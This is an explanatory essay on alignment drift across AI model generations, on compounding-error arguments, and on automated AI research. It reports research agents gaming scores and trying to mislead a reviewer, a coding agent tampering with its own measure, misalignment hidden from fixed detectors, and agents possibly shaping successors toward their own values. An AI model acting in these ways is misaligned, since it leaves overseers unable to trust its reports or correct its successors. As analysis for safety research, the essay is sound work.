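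Each figure averages three runs, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance. Still, every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or 4. The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. Cybercrime made up 47% to 83% of successful attacks in the first three generations but only 2% in Gemma 4, where misinformation made up 53%. Attacks that succeeded on one generation rarely worked on another, so reusing an old set of attacks could make a new model look safer than it is.

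In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 harmful requests, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors, and had people rate the replies. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Sonnet 3.5. They succeeded less often against Mistral's newer Pixtral model than its older one. Results for Alibaba's Qwen barely changed.

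The directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes. The paper reports a 4% fall in successful text-only attacks on the GPT models, but its raw rates rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, so some of the increase may be a side effect of making the models more willing to answer.

Values also differ between releases when nobody is attacking the model. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They report that successive models in the same family had different value profiles, and that answers from later GPT, Qwen and Llama models clustered more tightly. The clustering did not tighten at every step, however, and the paper's measure of spread rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

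None of these comparisons can show that a predecessor's outputs caused the change. Developers may alter a model's size, human data, safety training and refusal policy between releases, and Ford and colleagues could not check for such changes because they had access only through the companies' interfaces. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train two successors that differ only in whether the older model's outputs were used in training, then compare their values.

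## Will small errors compound or be corrected?

Some researchers expect small faults to build up as each model shapes the next. Others expect a well-behaved model to help its developers find and remove faults in its successor. In experiments on small models, some traits faded over the generations, some persisted and some grew. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on the largest models over enough generations to see which would happen there, so the disagreement rests mostly on theory.

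### A model with one number

A simple model captures much of this disagreement in one number. Suppose a developer could measure how far a model's values have moved from the intended ones, and every generation adds one unit of new error. The number a is the factor by which a generation multiplies the deviation it inherits:

deviation next = a × deviation now + 1

If a is below one, each generation corrects part of the inherited deviation. If a is exactly one, all of it passes on, and if a is above one, it grows. The table shows a lineage that starts with no deviation, using invented values of a:

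| a | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | Levels off at 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | Grows by 1 each generation |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 187 | Grows faster and faster |

If a is 1.2, a cap that stopped the lineage after five generations instead of 20 would reduce the final deviation by 96%. If a is 0.8, the same cap would reduce it by about a third, and the developer would give up 15 generations of possible improvement to avoid 1.5 units of deviation.

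Real models can deviate in many ways at once, and each tendency may have its own value of a. If nine tendencies have an a of 0.8 and a tenth has 1.2, the tenth accounts for about four fifths of the total deviation by generation 20. An evaluator who tested only the first nine would think the lineage had stabilised.

### Compounding without recovery

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors. It also described a hopeful alternative, in which models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to solve safety problems that people have not. They might also be wise enough to stop development if they could not solve those problems. Anthropic did not estimate how likely either outcome is.

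Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that essay with Marina Favaro. A month earlier, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He also gave a numerical version of the compounding argument, which The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500:

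0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

This calculation treats alignment as all or nothing, gives every generation the same chance of failure, and assumes that a lineage never recovers. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a misaligned lineage has a 1% chance of returning to alignment in each generation, perhaps because someone notices the fault. The chance of being aligned after 500 generations is then about 91%, and it stays close to that level however long the lineage continues. Clark's figures are for a lineage in which nothing corrects errors, so we can't use them to determine whether errors will be corrected.

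Biology offers an example of a lineage that survives constant copying errors. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genome can be before such errors destroy it. If copying gets each letter wrong with probability u, a genome of L letters comes out perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is the same multiplication as Clark's. But evolution also includes selection. If the original sequence reproduces σ times as fast as the faulty copies, it survives as long as

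σ × (1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly L < (ln σ) / u

With one error per 10,000 letters and σ equal to 2, the limit is about 6,900 letters. A shorter genome can last indefinitely, even if nearly half of its copies contain a mistake. In a longer genome, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and variants replace the original sequence. Biologists call this limit the error threshold.

The comparison suggests that a lineage's survival depends more on the balance between error and correction than on the number of generations. It can't supply a threshold for AI, because a neural network has no letters that mutate independently, and many different settings of its weights produce nearly the same behaviour. Developers can also return to a saved model, which a virus can't do. Selection is less dependable in AI development, because developers can reject a misaligned model only if they detect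 the misalignment, whereas a harmful mutation slows a virus's reproduction whether or not anyone notices it.

### Can drift get past a fixed set of tests?

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal built an argument on this weakness in November 2025. Their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" is that an AI system which starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, including training, new memories and the system's own reflection on its values. Under the hypothesis, this would happen even if developers selected for apparent alignment, as long as their measures were fixed and unreliable. They offer it as a possibility to investigate and do not think it always holds.

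In one hypothetical scenario, developers use lie detectors to find agents that have drifted, then retrain those agents until the detectors stop flagging them. A corrected agent may drift again, but an agent that drifts in a way the detectors miss never gets corrected, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time. New detectors slow this process, but the agents eventually drift in ways that the new detectors miss too.

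The drift argument extends the problem of overoptimisation against a fixed reward model. Researchers already use a kind of cap to prevent overoptimisation, by limiting the number of training steps. Drift happens through random changes rather than optimisation, so models should come upon the flaws in fixed alignment measures more slowly than they do in reinforcement learning.

Clymer and colleagues argue that an aligned model, like a warm pot in a cold room, is in an unusual state that random changes would tend to end. They also raise a serious objection to this argument. A model that successfully hides its misalignment is in an unusual state too, so they need a reason why drift would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back again. One possibility is that far more goals are compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned. Clymer and colleagues know of no test of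 this claim.

#### Two toy models

To estimate how fast drift might happen, they simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All the agents start aligned, and each has a randomly chosen probability of drifting and a randomly chosen detectability. Selection weeds out the fast drifters, so the survivors drift more and more slowly. The expected time before an agent drifts grows in proportion to the number of steps, t. The chance of drifting at step t is then roughly c/t for some constant c, and these chances add up to

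c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t), or roughly c × ln t

Alignment therefore declines about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Stopping at step 100 instead of step 1,000 would then avoid only about a third of the loss, because most of it happens early. But when the starting population contained fewer slow drifters, much more misalignment accumulated before the rate levelled off. Nobody knows which population real AI systems resemble, and the paper concludes that drift could be either very quick or too slow to matter.

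The other toy model is a training run with only four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and variability of a detector that measures alignment. Training rewards capability and a high detector score, and occasionally pushes alignment down. The detector's score is

score = min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

where the noise averages one. If the model is 80% aligned and the bias is 10%, the detector reports about 90%. Because the score can't exceed 1, extra bias protects it from unlucky noise without any cost, so training increases the bias. Corrections have the same side effect. When the detector reports misalignment, training can raise the score by improving alignment or by adding bias, and it does some of each. Eventually a model that is half misaligned can still get a perfect score.

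This result assumes that corrupting the detector carries no penalty. A real detector might rely on internal representations that the model also needs for writing code, so distorting them would make the model less capable. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. The result also assumes that developers train directly against the detector. If they used it only to decide which models to keep, they would avoid this training pressure but still face the slower selection effect in the simulated population.

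#### Does it happen in practice?

Their own experiment tested only the first part of the hypothesis, that models drift when nobody selects for alignment. They gave models dilemmas in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one, a model had to help a company lobby against a mandatory off-switch for AI, and could either assess the technical difficulties honestly or exaggerate them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted little. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned during finetuning and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers call the results inconclusive.

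Clymer and colleagues also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that was not trained to be harmless or honest. If the hypothesis were true, this model should have been much more likely than others to pursue misaligned goals, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents, but think it might still hold for more powerful systems, which could change faster and be better at hiding their intentions.

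The hypothesis also applies only to fixed measures. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, fresh judgments from outside the loop kept a reward model useful for several rounds. A developer who keeps improving the tests may therefore stay ahead of drift, if the improvements come faster than new kinds of hidden misalignment.

### Would a corrigible model correct its successor?

The best-known argument that errors will be corrected is that the models themselves could help correct them. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) described corrigible AI systems, which help people discover whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes and stay in control. He argued that a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible over time.

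An ordinary agent would prefer to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it had learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent would instead try to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even where its own understanding of them was wrong. Suppose a corrigible agent mistakenly believes that its overseer values speed over accuracy. It can still know that the overseer would want such a mistake corrected, so it would help people check the belief before passing it on.

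Christiano calls the set of starting points from which this works a "basin of attraction". Developers would only have to make the first model close enough to what they want for it to start inside the basin. He compares such a lineage to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide them back after a small mistake, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal.

He thinks the necessary understanding is easy to learn. A model can predict that people dislike being lied to, or that they want a machine to stop when they press the off button, without a detailed theory of human values. More capable models should predict such things better. If this is right, *a* could stay below one as capability rises.

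The argument requires the model to care about its overseer's current wishes, including the wish to be able to correct it. If a model accepts correction only because it believes it shares people's long-term goals and that cooperating serves them, even a slight disagreement about those goals could give it a reason to resist. Christiano also warned that his argument was informal, and that some small changes could still move a model outside the region where its errors would be corrected. He did not consider learned corrigibility adequate protection in unfamiliar situations, because a model that learned it from examples might fail to apply it there.

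### How wide is the basin?

In the one-number model, if there is a basin, a is below one near the intended values but may exceed one farther away. This makes a cap more useful than it appears from the first row of the table. If a stayed at 0.8, the deviation would level off at 5. But if the edge of the basin lies at a deviation of 4, the lineage crosses it in the eighth generation, and a may then be above one. A cap of five generations would return the lineage to an anchor when its deviation was 3.4, still inside the basin.

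The basin could also be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A model might readily accept corrections to its factual mistakes but become slightly more flattering with each generation. The basin corrects errors reliably only if a is below one for every change that training is likely to cause. Christiano proposes designing systems whose likely successors all stay in the part of the landscape that resembles a ravine. It is uncertain whether current training does this. If graders reward a reassuring report more than an honest account of a fault, training will work against the tendency the basin depends on.

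Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that correction will stop working too early. Developers can find and fix the faults that appear in their tests, but the most important faults may appear only under conditions they can't yet test. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake, yet must promise it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of use. Lake tests reveal leaks and poor handling, but predicting the effects of salt, rust and large waves requires a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

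Developers lack a good theory of how a model's training affects its behaviour in conditions very different from those in training, such as after it has helped run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought at length about its aims. When they see bad behaviour, they can train against examples of it until it stops, but that may leave the cause in place and remove the only visible evidence of it.

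A corrigible model may not help much, because it would also have to guess how it will change. Similarly, a person can sincerely promise to follow a rule and later, after thinking harder about it, decide that the rule was only a habit. Gillen accepts that every fault developers find improves the odds, but expects this benefit to run out quickly. Gillen therefore considers the approach almost certain to fail, but acknowledges that deliberately looking for possible flaws could make the danger seem greater than it is.

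Christiano's argument is mainly about what a model would want, and Gillen's about what anyone could know in time. They conflict most directly over the period when a model is starting to change. A commenter on Gillen's essay asked why a model could not notice a problem partway through and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but thought many changes of mind would be too sudden. Another commenter said that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts that a pastor could notice. Gillen partly accepted the comparison, but added that a slow build-up can still end in a sudden crisis.

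If misalignment usually develops gradually and visibly, frequent checks and a cooperative model could keep *a* below one. If it develops suddenly, or the model hides its early signs, the lineage could look stable until it was too late to correct it. Experiments could measure how often each happens, but results from today's models might not apply to much more capable ones.

### Trusting a successor one can't predict

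The related question of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself is older than large language models. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, the successor could not be much more intelligent. The agent therefore has to rely on general features of the successor's design, much as a weak chess player can expect a champion to win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

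*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces a formal version of this question to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who studied "tiling agents" in 2013. An agent tiles if it approves of successors that reason and choose as it does, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. In a harder version of the problem, the successor must be more intelligent as well as trustworthy.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered agents that act only after proving that an action is safe. Before such an agent builds a successor that follows the same rule, it needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that if a sufficiently strong mathematical system could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it could prove any statement, including false ones. An agent that uses a consistent system can therefore fully trust only a successor that uses a weaker one.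 That successor could fully trust only one that was weaker still, so the agents would be able to prove less with every generation.

Demski's later *Understanding Trust* extends the question from one agent modifying itself to trust between "agent-moments", which may belong to different agents. Today's language models do not act on formal proofs, so Löb's obstacle does not limit them directly. But developers still face the practical version of the problem when they ask a model to help judge a successor whose reasoning neither they nor the model can fully follow.

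Even a perfect solution to tiling would only let an agent pass on its goals unchanged, so a model with slightly wrong goals would produce successors with the same slightly wrong goals. In the one-number model, this means a = 1 with no new error. Correcting the existing error requires something more, such as Christiano's corrigibility or an anchor outside the lineage.

### What would it take to measure a?

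Some experiments give rough values of *a* for particular traits. In Vo and colleagues' study, the owl preference kept about 90% of its strength per generation after the first, while Roe and colleagues found growth under continual DPO. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate the predictions those models made when their prompts included the word "Excellent". At the most misaligned point before the models began producing nonsense, compliance with harmful requests had risen from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in another. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise, so *a* can depend on a small detail of the training loop.

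Nobody has measured *a* for frontier models. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution over cycles of self-improvement. The paper reports that its safeguards kept alignment stable while quality improved on three types of benchmark task. Those tasks are very different from training successive generations of frontier models. Because the index measures change, it can't show by itself whether a model has moved towards or away from its developers' intentions.

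A more direct method would be to start two lineages that differ by a known amount in one tendency and train them in the same way. If each generation adds the same new error to both, subtracting one from the other removes it:

difference next = a × difference now

If a 10-point gap in sycophancy shrinks to 8 points after one generation, *a* is about 0.8 for that trait, and if the gap widens to 12 points, *a* is about 1.2. For the largest models, measuring *a* would mean paying for at least one extra training run, and the result would apply only to that trait and training method.

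Small measurement errors would also matter a great deal. In the original model, the deviation after five generations is 4.5 if a is 0.95 and 5.5 if a is 1.05, a difference that noisy tests could easily miss. After 50 generations, the deviation is 18 in the first case and 209 in the second. By the time the two paths clearly separated, a developer would have built many more generations. Anthropic similarly warns that people may be unable to build tools that show which trend they are on.

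## What changes when AI systems do the research themselves?

Most experiments so far have tracked text, grades or weights passed from one model to the next. A model that does research also produces code, data filters, tests and decisions about which experiments to keep. A fault in any of these can affect later models even if nobody trains them on a predecessor's output.

### One turn of the loop

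Researchers who improve a model mostly repeat five steps: they choose a question, write the code for an experiment, train a model, measure the result, and keep or discard the change. Whatever they keep becomes the starting point for the next experiment. In an automated research loop, AI agents do most of this work. An agent is a model that can run programs and use other tools over many steps.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a loop they had built to reduce faults such as deception in small open models. Four agents begin by surveying the literature. Five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. In each round, an agent:

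1. reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, then picks a method
2. writes a short paper describing the method before any result exists
3. submits its code to a monitor, also a Claude model, which rejects code that breaks the rules or doesn't match the paper
4. trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor
5. sends the trained model to a separate program for testing
6. posts the score and the code to a forum, where the other agents can build on them

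The agent never sees the test questions. It starts every round in a fresh session, with only a file of notes on what it has tried, and continues for up to 48 hours.

### Faults in code, filters and tests

Suppose an agent writes the program that prepares human documents for pretraining, and the program cuts off every document after 4,000 words. Scientific papers often discuss their limitations near the end, so the next model reads many claims without the caveats. Even if the developer trains each model from new random weights and uses no synthetic data, every later model will have the same gap for as long as the program stays in use.

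Data selection can shift a model's habits in a similar way. Suppose 20% of the human answers in a dataset express uncertainty, and an agent writes a filter that keeps half of those and 90% of the rest. Uncertain answers then make up about 12% of the training data, even though people wrote all of it. If the developer applies the same filter to fresh human text each time, the share stays at about 12%. But if each new model writes its own filter, a model trained on fewer uncertain answers may treat uncertainty as a sign of poor quality and filter out more of them.

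A faulty test may do the most lasting damage, because developers use it to choose which other changes to keep. If an agent tests for flattery using only questions about poems and essays, a model that flatters people only about their medical decisions will pass. The developers will keep that model and may tune the next one against the same test.

These examples are hypothetical, but AI systems already check much of the code that other AI systems write. At Anthropic, a Claude model reviews every proposed change to the codebase. The company estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The estimate is weak evidence of how well Claude catches its own mistakes, because Anthropic credits the reviewer with finding errors that its human engineers had missed, and a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots would catch fewer.

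Restarting each generation from the original weights does not fix faults of this kind. To return fully to an anchor, a developer would also have to restore the old code, filters and tests.

### How much of the research do AI systems do?

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

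Progress has been uneven across the steps of the loop. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and had models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

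At OpenAI, too, people still set the research priorities.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of these figures shows whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure that directly. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

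METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the estimates:

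| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the index estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

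METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this figure at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

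Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

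The published figures all point to faster progress, but how much faster is very uncertain, and the figures cover only tasks with clear answers. Anthropic was more cautious a few months earlier. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026), but it had become less confident of this because its tests no longer captured further improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

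### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument treats a model's capability as the product of better algorithms and more training compute, so their growth rates add:

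total growth = growth from algorithms + growth from training compute

Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms instead used to contribute two thirds of the total, their progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

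Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast with the same computing power for experiments takes about six times the labour (2.5²). Cotra's range is four to nine times. The multiple rises to roughly ten after several months at the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally report a figure of about 12.

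The result depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that labour counts for half of algorithmic progress. If it counted for two thirds, the same calculation would give about four times the labour, and if it counted for one third, about 16 times. In any of these cases, an hour of human attention has to cover several times as much research as before, which makes a bad filter or a narrow test easier to miss.

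### Agents that do alignment research

The same abilities could help people find faults. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

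Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, those would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also had more time, working a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and they used about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97% is evidence that agents can search well within a fixed task, not that they solved the problem of supervision.

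The August study covered ten faults and trained models of two to seven billion parameters. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. With improvements of 90%, 90% and zero, an ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gained nothing by neglecting one benchmark. Chen and colleagues report how much of the distance to a perfect score the best method closed:

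| Fault | Distance closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

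The faults had different benchmarks and often different models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the agents made the least progress on sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues had named as a fault that could plausibly strengthen over generations. The best methods also reduced every fault on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

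These gains came with worse instruction-following, which the study's capability check did not catch. A method failed the check only if it clearly lowered the score on one of three general tests. The best method for each of the ten faults lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. If developers compared each generation only with the one before, a model could lose ten points every time and never fail. Comparing every generation with the same original model would reveal the total loss.

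Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults the ideas covered. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents.

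In the part of the study closest to a real lineage, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial alignment training but little of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

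This is promising evidence that a model can help align a stronger one, at least on faults that people have already named and measured. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the main experiments, Claude models also ran the agents, approved their code, conducted the audits and judged the results, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected every stage.

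### Why measurable goals are safer to automate

If an agent tries to make a model refuse disguised requests for harmful help, people can test the result on requests the agent has never seen. No comparable test exists for an agent's theory of how future models might deceive their developers, so someone has to read the theory and decide whether it is right. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous in such cases because people can misjudge the work and miss the agent's errors.

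Having another model make the judgment may not solve this yet. Anthropic reports that Claude carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do, but that people are still better at deciding which results to trust.

Chen and colleagues warn that if laboratories automate only the measurable work, alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test takes a long time. A laboratory could automate each measurable task safely and still build new models faster than it learns to check them.

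### Agents that game the score

A clear score is safer only if agents improve it honestly. Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it created training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. A few agents also tried to mislead the automated reviewer.

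Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. But at a rate of 2.4%, a search through 150 methods would include three or four such attempts, and a loop that keeps the highest score will favour any that succeed. The count includes only cheating that a Claude monitor could recognise. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a model with a stronger drive for reward might behave very differently.

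*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes an earlier and clearer case, in which a coding agent rewrote its own program. The language model inside it stayed frozen, so each version passed only code to the next. Versions with higher scores were more likely to become parents of new ones. Over many steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. But when the researchers asked the system to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used, one version scored highly by tampering with the measure instead of solving the problem. The researchers noticed because they could inspect the changes. If they had kept that version because of its score, its descendants could have inherited the altered code without any training.

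A research agent might also shape a successor to share its values, which need not lower the score. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues blocked the most direct way to do this by forbidding agents to train the small models on text the agents had written. With Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5's whole task was to create training data, although the winning examples came from simple templates and public datasets. A monitor that looks for cheating would probably miss a dataset that raised the score without cheating but also moved the successor towards the agent's preferences.

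There is very little direct evidence on whether models do this when they have the chance. Researchers could test it by having agents with different known preferences each improve a copy of the same model, then comparing the preferences of the resulting models.

### People still choose the goals

Sceptics argue that the most important part of research is the part people still do, choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust. On this view, an agent that runs experiments quickly is a very good assistant but will not produce its own successor, however many experiments it runs. This has some support from METR, which found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

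Anthropic takes the objection seriously but replies that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Claude's judgment may improve too. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI systems able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

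Human direction can still limit the pace. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people spend a tenth of their research time setting directions and AI makes the other nine tenths s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

When s is 10, research goes 5.3 times as fast, and when s is 100, it goes 9.2 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed ten times unless people also choose directions faster or let AI systems choose them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

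When people choose the goal, they also leave many decisions to the agents. In the August study, people picked the ten faults and the benchmarks, while the agents picked the methods and the data. The 30 runs that began with a human's idea did no better than the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On their own, the agents mostly followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, so a flaw in that approach could have affected almost every model they trained.

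## What could a cap on generations count, and what would it prevent?

Rare words disappear over rounds of synthetic data, some traits grow over rounds of continual preference training, and a bad filter does harm for as long as nobody rereads its code. A cap that counts one of these things may do nothing about the others. The table compares five possible caps:

| What the cap counts | Failure it addresses | Who could check the count | Cost in lost improvement |
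|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of synthetic data since the last human data | Model collapse | The developer, from its data records | Low if good human data exist |
| Rounds of continual training before reinitialisation | Growing traits and damage stored in the weights | The developer, or an auditor with the saved models | High if restarts are frequent |
| Self-play or preference rounds in one run | Overoptimisation, and loops that run out of new material | The developer, from its training logs | Low with a weak verifier, high with an exact one |
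| Capability gained since the last full review | Tests and overseers that fall behind the model | Outside evaluators, by testing the model | None up to the limit, then a delay |
| Consecutive generations without human direction | Faults in code, filters and tests that people no longer notice | An auditor with the research logs | Almost none today, possibly large later |

### What each cap would do

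A limit on rounds of synthetic data matters mainly for developers who discard their old data, since keeping the original human text already limits collapse. The rule also has to specify how much human data resets the count. In the diffusion loops that Khelifa and colleagues analysed, a round with 1% fresh human data leaves 98% of the inherited error, and a round with 50% leaves 25%. A minimum share of human data would therefore do more to limit collapse than a maximum number of rounds.

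Roe and colleagues doubted that companies would accept regular restarts from the original weights. The amount of extra training depends on how often restarts happen. Suppose a developer puts a model through ten rounds of post-training, each with a new batch of data. If every round continues from the latest weights, the developer trains on ten batches. If every round restarts and repeats all the earlier batches, the total is 1 + 2 + ... + 10, or 55. With a cap of five continual rounds, the only restart comes at round six and the total is 15.

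A developer can restart with less compute by training the original weights on the latest model's outputs. This can recover much of the lost skill in one round, but traits can come back with the skill, as the owl preference did in Vo and colleagues' experiment. Pretraining a new base model from random weights would also reset the count to zero, even if older models wrote much of the pretraining text.

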